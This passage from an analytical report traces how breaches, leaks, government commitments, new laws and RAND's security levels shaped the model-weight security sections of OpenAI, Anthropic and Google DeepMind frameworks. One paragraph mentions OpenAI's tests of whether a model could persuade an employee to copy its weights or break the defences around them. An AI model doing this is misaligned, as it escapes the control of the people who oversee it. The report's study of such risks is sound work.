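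Bourgeois's statement is some evidence that there was only one incident, because she listed "this incident" among the things she said Aschenbrenner had mischaracterised. However, she was answering a newspaper that had already linked the breach to his interview, and she may simply have accepted that link. Aschenbrenner may also have learned about the breach after joining OpenAI and later remembered it as a new event.

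A second incident would probably have happened in the second half of 2023, but no public account describes it. Even so, one can't assume that Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in response to the earlier breach. If the memo influenced OpenAI's security, that is therefore not evidence that the breach did.

### OpenAI's security steps

OpenAI took five public steps on security between the breach and the Times story, in addition to signing the White House commitments with other companies in July 2023.

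| Date | Step | What it covers | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | Weights and algorithmic secrets, if a model reaches "high" risk or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Catastrophic risks from more powerful models |
| 3 May 2024 | Post on secure infrastructure | Mainly weights | Growing threats from sophisticated attackers |
| 28 May 2024 | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security decisions across the company | Training of the next frontier model had begun |
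| 5 June 2024 | Post on research infrastructure | Weights and algorithmic secrets on research computers | To help other laboratories secure their systems |
| 13 June 2024 | Appointment of Paul Nakasone to the board | Oversight of security | Growing importance of cybersecurity as AI improves |

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to harden security under the heading "Asset Protection". This might require "restricting access to critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights". The company might also limit access to a short list of named people and put them through a strict approval process.

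The first of the two posts, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), is about protecting weights that have to stay online so customers can use the model. OpenAI proposed keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the AI chips, and letting only authorised chips decrypt them. Its other proposals included cutting sensitive systems off from the internet, stopping a cloud provider's staff from reaching the weights, and remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data. Much of this was a plan for future research, and OpenAI wrote that the success of the encryption technology was "far from given".

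A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described protections already in place. Access to the storage that held sensitive weights required approval from several people and expired after a set period. The research computers could send data only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI had also hired an outside consultancy to try to break in. The post came out one day after Patel's interview with Aschenbrenner. The company may have timed the post, but it must have built the systems earlier.

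The Safety and Security Committee consisted of four directors (including the chief executive, Sam Altman) and five company experts (including the head of security, Matt Knight). OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. It also promised to consult former cybersecurity officials. OpenAI formed the committee in the same month that it disbanded the superalignment team, when it was facing criticism over its priorities, so it had a reason to show that it took safety seriously even without the breach.

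Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he was unusually well qualified to question executives about foreign espionage. OpenAI (2024) listed "our sensitive model weights" among the things it had to secure when it announced his appointment, but it did not mention any incident.

### How well the measures fit

To prevent a similar breach, OpenAI would have had to protect its employees' conversations. It could have limited each forum about model design to the people working on that model, deleted old messages sooner, or watched for accounts that read unusually many of them. None of the five public steps specifically covers staff messaging. The two posts are mainly about data centres and research computers, which the hacker never entered, and blocking outgoing traffic from a training cluster would not stop someone from reading a chat forum.

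In the June post, OpenAI described a system that detects unusual logins and asks for further verification when a login looks risky. If the hacker had used a stolen password and the system had protected the messaging service, it might have kept the hacker out. But OpenAI described the system only as part of its research infrastructure.

The clause in the Preparedness Framework fits the breach better, because it covers algorithmic secrets and would restrict them to fewer people. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to its staff forum in early 2023, a hacker who got in might have found much less. However, the restriction depends on a model's risk rating, and the breach had nothing to do with how dangerous any model was. A company that had just lost design details would have reason to restrict access to them straight away, whatever the rating.

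OpenAI also considered quite different thieves, including the models themselves. Its illustrative tests include whether a model can persuade an employee to copy the weights to a new location and whether it can break through the defences around its own weights. In another example, a highly persuasive model needs protection from foreign disinformation groups. These concerns come from what future models might do and who might want to misuse them, and have little to do with an individual reading staff messages.

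Aschenbrenner's memo fits the clause better than the breach does. He says he warned about the theft of both weights and algorithmic secrets, the two assets OpenAI named in the framework. He also wrote his brainstorming document on preparedness and security a couple of months after the superalignment team was announced, so about three months before the framework came out. But the memo is not public, and Aschenbrenner described it only after OpenAI had published the framework. Both terms may also have been common at the company already.

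The memo might also have influenced the rules on informing the board, though the board's conflict with Altman is a more obvious explanation. Under the framework, directors receive a monthly report on risks, and they get certain documents "without needing to proactively ask". Regular reports would make it less necessary for an employee to go to directors privately, but the framework did not create a channel for individual employees to do so. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he had returned within days. That public breakdown between the directors and the chief executive gave OpenAI good reason to set out what the board should be told.

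### Who could have pressed for these changes

The Times story appeared three weeks after Nakasone's appointment, the last of the five steps, so public pressure over the breach could not have prompted any of them. If the breach influenced any of the steps, it did so through people who already knew about it, such as executives, employees and directors.

The steps in June 2024 are a partial exception. Patel's interview, which mentioned a major security incident, came out nine days before Nakasone's appointment, and the Times was already interviewing AI executives for its story that month. OpenAI may therefore have expected unwelcome coverage. But companies rarely recruit a director in nine days, so any such expectation more likely affected the timing of the announcement than the choice of Nakasone.

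OpenAI probably made some changes because of the breach. Bourgeois said the company had "addressed" it before Aschenbrenner joined, and therefore well before the Preparedness Framework. This statement is the best public evidence that the breach affected OpenAI's security, but the company has not explained what it did. The changes could have ranged from changing some passwords to redesigning its internal systems.

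Knight gave the Times a different explanation for OpenAI's efforts: "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT." ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so on his account the security programme was well under way when the hacker got in. This makes it less likely that the breach was the main reason for the later measures, though it could still have sped them up or changed their priorities. Knight's statement included no figures on spending or staff from before and after the breach, and as head of security he had an interest in showing that the company was not caught unprepared.

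OpenAI (2023) called the framework "one more way in which we are meeting our voluntary commitments" of July 2023, and acknowledged that other organisations had published Responsible Scaling Policies. It did not mention the breach, but that is almost no evidence against the breach's influence, because OpenAI was still keeping the breach secret.

The Preparedness Framework therefore matches the breach only weakly. Its clause on algorithmic secrets partly addresses the loss, but the clause would be sensible even if no breach had happened. Only timing connects the breach to the other four steps.

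The memo is also only weakly linked to the framework. It matches the clause more closely than the breach does, but almost all the evidence about its contents and the board's reaction comes from Aschenbrenner.

The breach became public on 4 July 2024, so any effects of the disclosure would have come later. US senators questioned OpenAI about its security that summer, and the company tightened access to its secrets in 2025.

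## Did government requests turn incidents into company commitments?

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the US, British and South Korean governments asked AI companies to protect their model weights, and several companies referred to these requests in their policies. An incident could have influenced a company indirectly, by alarming officials who then asked the whole industry for better security. That would help explain why the companies' policies do not mention incidents at other firms.

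The explanation works only if the incident influenced officials and the officials influenced the company. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an incident led officials to make a request, and a 70% chance that such a request changed a company's policy. The chance that the incident changed the policy through a request is then 14%. There is good evidence that officials influenced companies, but the officials' published texts contain little to suggest that incidents influenced them.

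### What the governments asked for

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same wording on model weights as the July text.

On 27 October, just before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices that leading developers could adopt. Three days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government announced jointly with South Korea.

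| Text | Date | What it asks for on weights | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Companies will "treat unreleased AI model weights for models in scope as core intellectual property" | Voluntary |
| UK document | 27 October 2023 | Companies should know their AI assets, including weights, and "take appropriate action to protect them" | Guidance |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Companies must tell the government who owns and holds the weights, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protect them | Binding until January 2025 |
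| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies will invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Voluntary |

The White House text also lists limited access, a programme to detect insider threats, and a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". The UK document has more detail on staff. It suggests that companies make their board responsible for protective security, screen employees and contractors according to their role, and watch for problems throughout their careers. But the British government stressed that it was not requiring any particular combination of practices.

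The executive order was the only one of the four with legal force. It required companies to report on their security but set no minimum standard. President Trump revoked it in one of his first acts after returning to office (Fortune, 2025).

### Did officials have an incident in mind?

In July 2023, officials probably knew about only one of the three main incidents, the LLaMA leak. OpenAI had not told law enforcement about its breach, and Google had not yet discovered that an engineer was copying its chip files.

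The White House did not mention LLaMA, or any other leak or breach, in the commitments. In its September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it justified protecting weights by calling them "the most essential part of an AI system". The companies agreed that it was vital to release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. That wording and the phrase "unsanctioned release" are the closest the White House came to alluding to LLaMA. Both could describe a leak by an approved researcher as well as a theft, but anyone worried about weights in general might also have used them.

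The commitments would not have prevented the LLaMA leak. They cover only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, and LLaMA was weaker than those. They also let each company decide when to release a model and to whom. Officials responding to the leak would probably have asked how companies vet the outsiders who receive weights, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did in their letter to Meta. The security commitments don't address the OpenAI breach either, because they cover only weights and the hacker took algorithmic secrets.

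The two senators clearly had LLaMA in mind that summer, but they did not speak for the White House. Their letter came six weeks before the commitments, and the hearing at which Blumenthal brought up the leak came four days after them. Vice President Harris had met the heads of leading laboratories in May, as GovAI notes, so the administration was already interested in these companies before the letter. Officials may have discussed LLaMA privately, for example in the cybersecurity briefings they gave the laboratories before July, but they may equally have discussed attacks that never became public.

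In their section on security, British officials cited the SolarWinds breach, which did not involve AI. Hackers had broken into the networks of a software company's customers by hiding malicious code in its updates, and officials used the case to argue that developers should check their suppliers. That they named this breach but not the LLaMA leak in the same section is some evidence that the leak was not their main concern. Elsewhere they warned that a dangerous model could cause harm if it were "leaked, stolen, or otherwise unintentionally distributed", but gave this as a reason to assess risks before training.

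By the Seoul summit, Mistral had confirmed its leak, federal prosecutors had charged the Google engineer, and a report commissioned by the US State Department had warned about security at AI laboratories. These events did not change what the negotiators asked for. The main line on weights in the Seoul commitments repeats the heading of the White House's commitment from ten months earlier. A second passage adds "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of how companies could keep risks below their own thresholds, but it is no more specific.

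Announcing the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the British prime minister and technology secretary and a South Korean minister gave transparency, global standards and the benefits of AI as reasons for it. None of them mentioned a leak or a theft. Meta and Mistral both signed and could keep publishing models, as Meta had under the White House commitments.

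Judging by the published texts, only timing links the LLaMA leak to the governments' requests. An account from someone who negotiated the White House text, or drafts showing that the commitment on weights first appeared after the leak, could make the link much stronger. But officials had reason to ask for that commitment even without the leak, since weights are valuable and easy to copy.

### What companies did with the requests

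The White House commitments most clearly influenced Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023. Anthropic described its security measures as "a superset of our recent voluntary commitments", so they include everything in the White House text and more. It also promised to treat weights as core intellectual property, in keeping with those commitments.

Anthropic made this promise even though it did not believe that "merely possessing today's models poses significant risk of catastrophe", so rising capability, the usual rival explanation for stronger security, doesn't explain this part of the policy. Anthropic also went beyond the White House commitments it had signed. Those commitments excluded Claude 2 by name, but Anthropic put Claude 2 in ASL-2 and so applied the measures to it.

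It is less clear how much Anthropic's security changed. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to guard the weights, and four days after signing, Anthropic recommended stricter controls than the White House's. The request may have led it to publish a promise to do things it was already doing. The request also doesn't explain the extra measures in the superset, such as reviewing suppliers' security, logging visitors and isolating systems from one another. Anthropic based its summary of those measures on RAND work that had not yet been published.

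OpenAI also connected its policy with the government requests. In October 2023, it sent the Bletchley summit an update on how it was meeting the July commitments, which described the Preparedness Framework it was developing (OpenAI, 2023). When OpenAI published the framework in December, it called the framework another way of meeting the commitments. Both statements link the framework to the commitments as a whole, which also cover testing, watermarks and research on bias. OpenAI did not say that the White House had influenced the framework's security clause in particular.

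A later OpenAI report, from before the Paris summit in February 2025, is more specific. OpenAI (2025) listed its investments in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which is almost the wording of the commitment, and pointed to its earlier description of how it secures its research computers. But when OpenAI published that description in June 2024, it said it wanted to help other laboratories. A company reporting on a promise will naturally list any relevant work, including work it would have done anyway.

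Google DeepMind cited the British document in May 2024, in a footnote to the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The footnote also lists the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI and a post by METR. The company said that the "broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed its framework. It evidently took that term from the British government, which used it for what Anthropic and METR called responsible scaling.

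However, the footnote concerns the general method of setting capability thresholds and planning safeguards for them. Google DeepMind's table of security levels sets out increasingly strict technical limits on access to weights and compares them with RAND's levels. It has little in common with the British advice on screening staff and checking suppliers. The British document therefore has a stated link to the framework's general method, but not to its security measures.

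The British government also asked companies directly for their policies in nine areas, including the security of weights. It lists responses from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, 22 days before the British document came out. The document could not have shaped those answers, although the government's questions did. On weights, Anthropic only referred to its July post. The request made it easier for outsiders to compare companies, but it did not lead Anthropic to promise new protection for its weights.

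Outside researchers used the British guidance to put pressure on companies. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared Anthropic's policy with the guidance and found that it did well on many of the practices they considered important. They criticised the policy for hardly covering when the company would alert the government to a dangerous model, and wanted outside checks on test results to start sooner. Their recommendations dealt mostly with risk thresholds and testing, and had little to do with theft.

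### How companies influenced the requests

Governments took many of their ideas from the companies. British officials said their document included practices some developers were already using, and that they had worked on it with companies, academics and civil society. Anthropic had published its policy 38 days earlier. The idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds thus went from METR and Anthropic to the British government, and Google DeepMind then cited all three. Because the British document drew partly on Anthropic's ideas, it was not a fully separate influence on Google DeepMind.

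At Seoul, too, the companies had already published their frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit, and Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said in the British announcement that the commitments would promote wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". OpenAI described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". The Seoul commitments may have helped keep these three companies to their promises, but they were not the reason the companies first made them.

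The Seoul commitments mattered more for companies without a framework, because those companies had agreed to publish one before the Paris summit. Meta published its framework in February, the month of the summit, and gave the commitments as its reason. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, published a second version on 4 February, less than a week before the summit, but it could have chosen the date for other reasons. Companies that wanted to be ready for Paris had to meet the deadline even if they had not suffered a theft.

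### When the requests became law

The companies that signed the White House commitments intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Such rules came first in the European Union and then in California.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for that security, so a developer can comply with modest protection if it describes that protection honestly.

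The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers its measures should stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state.

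| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that sign the chapter; other providers must meet the AI Act's requirements in another way |
| What they must protect | Unreleased weights, as described in their own framework | Models and their physical infrastructure, including unreleased weights |
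| What they must publish | The framework, and any important change to it with reasons, within 30 days | A summary of the framework, if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| When they must report stolen weights | If the theft leads to death or injury | If the breach is serious |

Neither text clearly covers a breach like the one at OpenAI in 2023, which did not reach the weights. Under California's SB 53, a company would not even have to report the theft of its weights if nobody got hurt.

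OpenAI says it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The security section covers unreleased weights, interfaces through which staff can reach them, insider threats and checks on the security measures, in the same order as the headings of the EU code's security appendix. OpenAI says that it encrypts the weights, requires several people to approve access, screens employees and contractors, and restricts what its models can send out. It had already described approval by several people and limits on outgoing traffic in 2024, so at least some of the measures it set out in response to the rules were not new.

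Anthropic likewise keeps legal compliance separate from its voluntary policy. On a page updated in July 2026, it says its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 is meant to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements and covers protecting model weights. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says it revised that policy in February 2026 to reflect its "current understanding of AI", and does not mention the law as a reason.

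Google DeepMind has a single framework and does not attribute its security changes to a law. According to the change log in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company raised the recommended security for several thresholds to "Security Level 2+" to protect against "non-state actors and insider threats". The added measures may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

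Those are the same two kinds of attacker that the EU code requires signatories to consider. Google DeepMind also gives "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" as an example of a security measure, which is the wording of one of the code's headings. Because the phrase is unusual, this is fairly strong evidence of a link to the EU code. The evidence for SB 53 is weaker, since Google DeepMind refers to it only in a footnote that links to Anthropic's compliance framework.

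The companies are also still trying to shape the rules. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write SB 53 and similar state laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

OpenAI's new framework also lets incidents formally influence its security policy. The company promises to review the document at least once a year, and its lawyers may consider factors including changes in the law and "other incidents affecting the industry". If it then makes an important change, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI made no such promise in 2023, when it could change its security after a breach without disclosing the breach or the change.

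## How much of the first frameworks' security text came from RAND?

Apart from governments, developers credited RAND, a research institute that studied the theft of model weights, most clearly as an outside source for their security measures. Anthropic based the security list in its September 2023 policy on RAND's unpublished work, and most of the list follows RAND closely. Google DeepMind wrote its own list in May 2024 and noted roughly which RAND level each step matched. OpenAI did not connect its Preparedness Framework to RAND, and the framework's clause on protecting assets sets no particular level of security.

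It is much harder to say whether RAND changed what the companies did. The companies' security staff advised RAND, so some of the measures may have come from them.

### How RAND built its security levels

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. RAND (2024) interviewed senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government information security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four AI experts who used to work at frontier AI organisations, and two experts on insider threats.

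RAND's researchers divided attackers into five classes by the resources and skills available to an operation. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. They included most of these because they found evidence that someone had used them in a real attack. They included a few newer or more secret methods because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts said they knew of real cases that were not public.

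Next, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. The published scores are rough averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND ignored an expert's claim that a class of attacker could not use a vector if such attackers were known to have used it.

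Finally, RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. If a vector scored above 1 for a class, the matching level had to include a defence against it. Each level also included everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What it should probably stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups on a low-priority job |
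| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies, and the most capable states, which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations to which those states give priority |

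One of the 38 vectors is a poorly guarded extra copy of the weights. A researcher may copy the weights to another server for an experiment and forget to delete them, or a training run may leave old versions behind. A thief can take such a copy without touching the well-protected one. RAND's examples come from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members on a laptop, which a thief stole. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups that were less well protected than its main systems. From SL2 upwards, a company therefore has to prevent stray copies or search its network for them regularly.

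The requirements grow quickly from SL3 to SL5. SL3 still resembles strict corporate security. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, more than one person must approve sensitive access, and the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. An attacker has to get through two independent layers of defence.

SL5 has eight such layers. Unless a model is serving customers, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules on moving data prevent even people with approved access from carrying much out of the room. Someone supervises everyone who enters. The company also meets the US government's standard for top secret intelligence. RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

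### What RAND warned about

RAND mainly warned that companies were not on course to protect much more capable models. They would have to start investing immediately because some measures could take years to put in place. Spending heavily on one kind of defence would not make up for neglecting another, since good software security does not stop a burglar or a bribed employee. Eight of the attack vectors were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so companies that had planned only for ordinary attackers might not have considered them.

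RAND also thought its scores might understate the danger. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list built from public cases would leave these out.

The experts agreed on much of SL1 and SL2, and on the seriousness of insider threats, but they disagreed widely about the highest levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

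Almost all the real incidents that RAND used as evidence were ordinary hacking and espionage, including the SolarWinds breach and Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme. RAND also named Google and Microsoft among organisations that had been severely breached despite investing heavily in security. Google's own past therefore gave it reasons to protect its secrets long before anyone wrote a safety framework.

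RAND cited the LLaMA and Mistral leaks only in its introduction, not in its list of attack vectors. Its examples of insiders there include Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer sentenced to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets, but not the Google engineer whom prosecutors had charged two months before the report came out. The OpenAI breach was not yet public.

There is little sign that these AI incidents influenced the companies through RAND. RAND's sentence on LLaMA is weak evidence that even that leak did, because it also mentions the Mistral leak of January 2024. RAND must therefore have written or revised the sentence months after Anthropic published its first policy.

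### How closely Anthropic followed RAND

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had developed its ASL-3 security measures in consultation with the RAND researchers whose report was then forthcoming. It also based its published summaries of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures on that report, and promised to publish fuller lists once the report came out. This is the clearest stated link between any outside research and a company's first security commitments.

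Comparing Anthropic's summary with RAND's final report shows how much they share.

| Anthropic's measure | Anthropic's level | Closest measure in RAND's final report | RAND's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate copies of the weights on company networks | ASL-2 | Regulate and monitor copies across the network | SL2 |
| Reward outsiders who find security flaws | ASL-2 | The same | SL2 |
| Run an insider risk programme | ASL-2 | Run an insider threat programme | SL3 |
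| Give staff access to weights through managed interfaces, not downloads | ASL-3 | Allow access only through software that reduces the risk of copying | SL3 |
| Limit the number of model queries for each set of credentials | ASL-3 | The same | SL3 |
| Set up honeypots (decoys that reveal intruders) | ASL-3 | The same | SL3 |
| Enforce security rules through code, with less reliance on manual compliance | ASL-3 | The same, in almost the same words | SL3 |
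| Let devices run only approved software | ASL-3 | Keep a strict list of permitted applications | SL4 |

Anthropic's ASL-3 summary contains about 28 separate measures. Of these, 22 have a close counterpart in RAND's overview of SL3, three match something at another RAND level and three have no clear counterpart. Another reader might divide the text differently, but the overlap would still be large.

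The two levels were also aimed at similar attackers. Anthropic meant ASL-3 to stop non-state attackers, which it defined as including hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies. RAND's SL3 covers all of these, as well as disgruntled employees.

Some of the matches mean little, because any competent security team would propose frequent software updates and mock attacks. The limit on queries is stronger evidence, because it addresses a danger specific to AI and would not come from an ordinary security checklist. Someone who queries a model enough times can work out part of its weights or train an imitation of it.

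Anthropic worked from RAND's drafts, so some measures may have changed level before the final report. But the main content seems to have been in place by 2023. VentureBeat reported that the interim version identified about 40 attack vectors, close to the 38 in the final report. Google DeepMind also took RAND levels up to L5 from the interim report, so the scale already existed.

Some of Anthropic's security text did not come from RAND. RAND's SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, but Anthropic put an insider programme in ASL-2, probably because the White House commitments it had signed two months earlier included one. Anthropic also promised to share its training techniques only with employees who needed to know them. RAND's report covered weights, not such algorithmic secrets, and RAND did not publish its separate study of them until 2026. Anthropic loosely modelled its numbered safety levels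 on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

### What Google DeepMind took from RAND

Google DeepMind cited RAND's interim report in a footnote to the table of security levels in its first framework, published on 17 May 2024. The company gave an approximate RAND equivalent for each level above the status quo.

| Google DeepMind's level | What it should achieve | Measures | RAND equivalent |
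|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | – | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access control, secure software development and red-team tests (mock attacks) | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Well-kept access lists, and records of each model's origin that nobody can forge | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models; separation of development models from those in use; locked-down storage; hardened machine learning tools; SLSA Build L3, a standard for proving where software came from | L3 |
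| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Significant restrictions on people who can reach weights on their own | Nobody outside the core research team has such access, except for a business need | L3–L4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Protection against exfiltration and stolen accounts for developers who still have such access | Access only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | L4 |
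| 4: Advanced protection | Humans generally cannot reach the weights, even with a colleague's approval, and even well-funded attackers struggle to exploit flaws | As little trusted software and hardware as possible; AI chips with confidential computing; dedicated hardware for high-value models | L5 |

Google DeepMind's measures differ from RAND's much more than Anthropic's do. Almost all of them concern which employees and machines can reach the weights. RAND's SL3 also covers suppliers, buildings, staff training and decoys, none of which appear in Google DeepMind's table.

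The two lists also place some measures at different levels. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it. Google DeepMind placed it at Level 4, roughly RAND's L5, but RAND's final report lists it at SL4. Google DeepMind called for proof of a model's origin under the SLSA standard at Level 1, roughly RAND's L3. RAND calls for the same standard, applied to all software, only at SL4.

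These differences suggest that Google DeepMind started from its own systems and then looked for the nearest RAND level. The stated link shows only that RAND gave the company a scale for comparison, not that it supplied the measures.

### The criticism that Google DeepMind had committed to nothing

A day after the framework came out, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman published *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024). He criticised the framework for making no commitments, noting that it often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He also pointed out that the company had not connected its security levels to its capability thresholds. If a model became able to help amateurs make biological weapons, for example, the framework did not specify whether the model's weights needed Level 1 protection or Level 4.

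The framework supports this criticism. Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause work or take additional steps if a model approached a threshold before "appropriate" protection was ready, but did not define the term. It listed matching thresholds to security levels as future work.

Stein-Perlman welcomed the comparison with RAND, whose levels he considered much more exhaustive. But he was disappointed that Google DeepMind described its current position as Level 0, because he had assumed it was already around Level 2 or 3. He also objected that some employees would still be able to access the weights on their own until Level 4. Anthropic had announced almost a year earlier that it was introducing two-party control, though he acknowledged that it had not said the work was finished.

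In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, a Google DeepMind employee said the framework left out many of RAND's measures "because we already do them", giving as examples an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, both from RAND's Level 3. The employee also doubted that Anthropic's two-party control achieved as much as Level 4, because a company that rents computers from a cloud provider must trust the provider not to look at its models. The employee explained the missing commitments by saying that Google DeepMind preferred to try the framework out first, since the science was at an early stage.

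The reply plausibly explains the short table, but it is a weak basis for judging Google's security. The employee admitted not knowing the details, and outsiders could not check the claim. The reply also doesn't address the main objection. A company that already does much of what RAND recommends should find it easier to promise a minimum level of security for a dangerous model.

The blogger Zvi was more forgiving, writing in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that any framework, even a highly incomplete and unambitious one, was far better than none. Google DeepMind filled part of the gap in February 2025, when the second version of its framework recommended a security level for each threshold.

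### Did RAND change the companies' plans?

RAND and the companies influenced each other. In its final report, RAND thanked Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, and Vijay Bolina, a security executive at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind thanked Bolina for contributing to its own framework, which it published the same month. He could have brought RAND's ideas to Google DeepMind or Google DeepMind's ideas to RAND, but the acknowledgements do not show which.

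RAND also thanked Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credited with helping to develop the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anne Neuberger, the White House adviser. The US government had briefed AI laboratories on cybersecurity. The people who wrote government requests, company policies and outside advice were talking to one another, so agreement among their texts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

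The written record shows influence in both directions. Anthropic used RAND's drafts in September 2023, and in May 2024 RAND cited the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as one reason for arranging its advice in levels. RAND wrote that its levels aligned with the existing policies and offered "a rough blueprint" for developing them.

The companies had probably planned some of the measures already. Anthropic had recommended two-party control two months before it published its policy. Many of RAND's experts understood that many organisations, not only AI developers, already used many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Google DeepMind's employee made the same point about RAND's Level 3.

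However, better wording can also affect what a company does. A developer that promises "strong security" can decide for itself what that means, but if it promises RAND's SL3, outsiders can compare its measures with a published list and ask which attackers those measures could stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 summary let outsiders do much of this, and it gave the company's staff a specific list to finish before training a more dangerous model. Google DeepMind's approximate equivalents gave outsiders less to check, because the company did not promise to reach any level.

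RAND therefore probably influenced Anthropic's security plans as well as the text of its framework, although outsiders can't tell how much. For Google DeepMind, there is good evidence only that RAND influenced the text. Comparing each company's security plans from before and after it saw RAND's drafts would show which measures were new.

### How Anthropic used RAND's findings in 2026

Anthropic later used the same research to explain why it would promise less. In version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could help expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and for AI that could replace large teams of top researchers. But it says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.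 For the weapons threshold, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic supported its case with RAND's finding that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Both points are in RAND's final report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now also argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of such a commitment.

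RAND's finding only partly supports this change. RAND did not say that SL4, the level in Anthropic's recommendations, was impossible, so the finding gives no reason to avoid committing to it. RAND also did not consider SL5 permanently out of reach. It deliberately left out measures that needed novel research, and it concluded that companies should start early on the ones that would take years. Anthropic partly follows this advice, since its plans include ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

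Anthropic knew from the start that stopping states would be very difficult. In 2023, it sketched security for ASL-4 that would make theft "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many employees helped them, and it expected this to require new research and several years of planning. By 2026, it gave much more weight to what its competitors were doing, an argument that does not come from RAND.

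## Did the theft of Google's AI chip secrets shape its safety framework?

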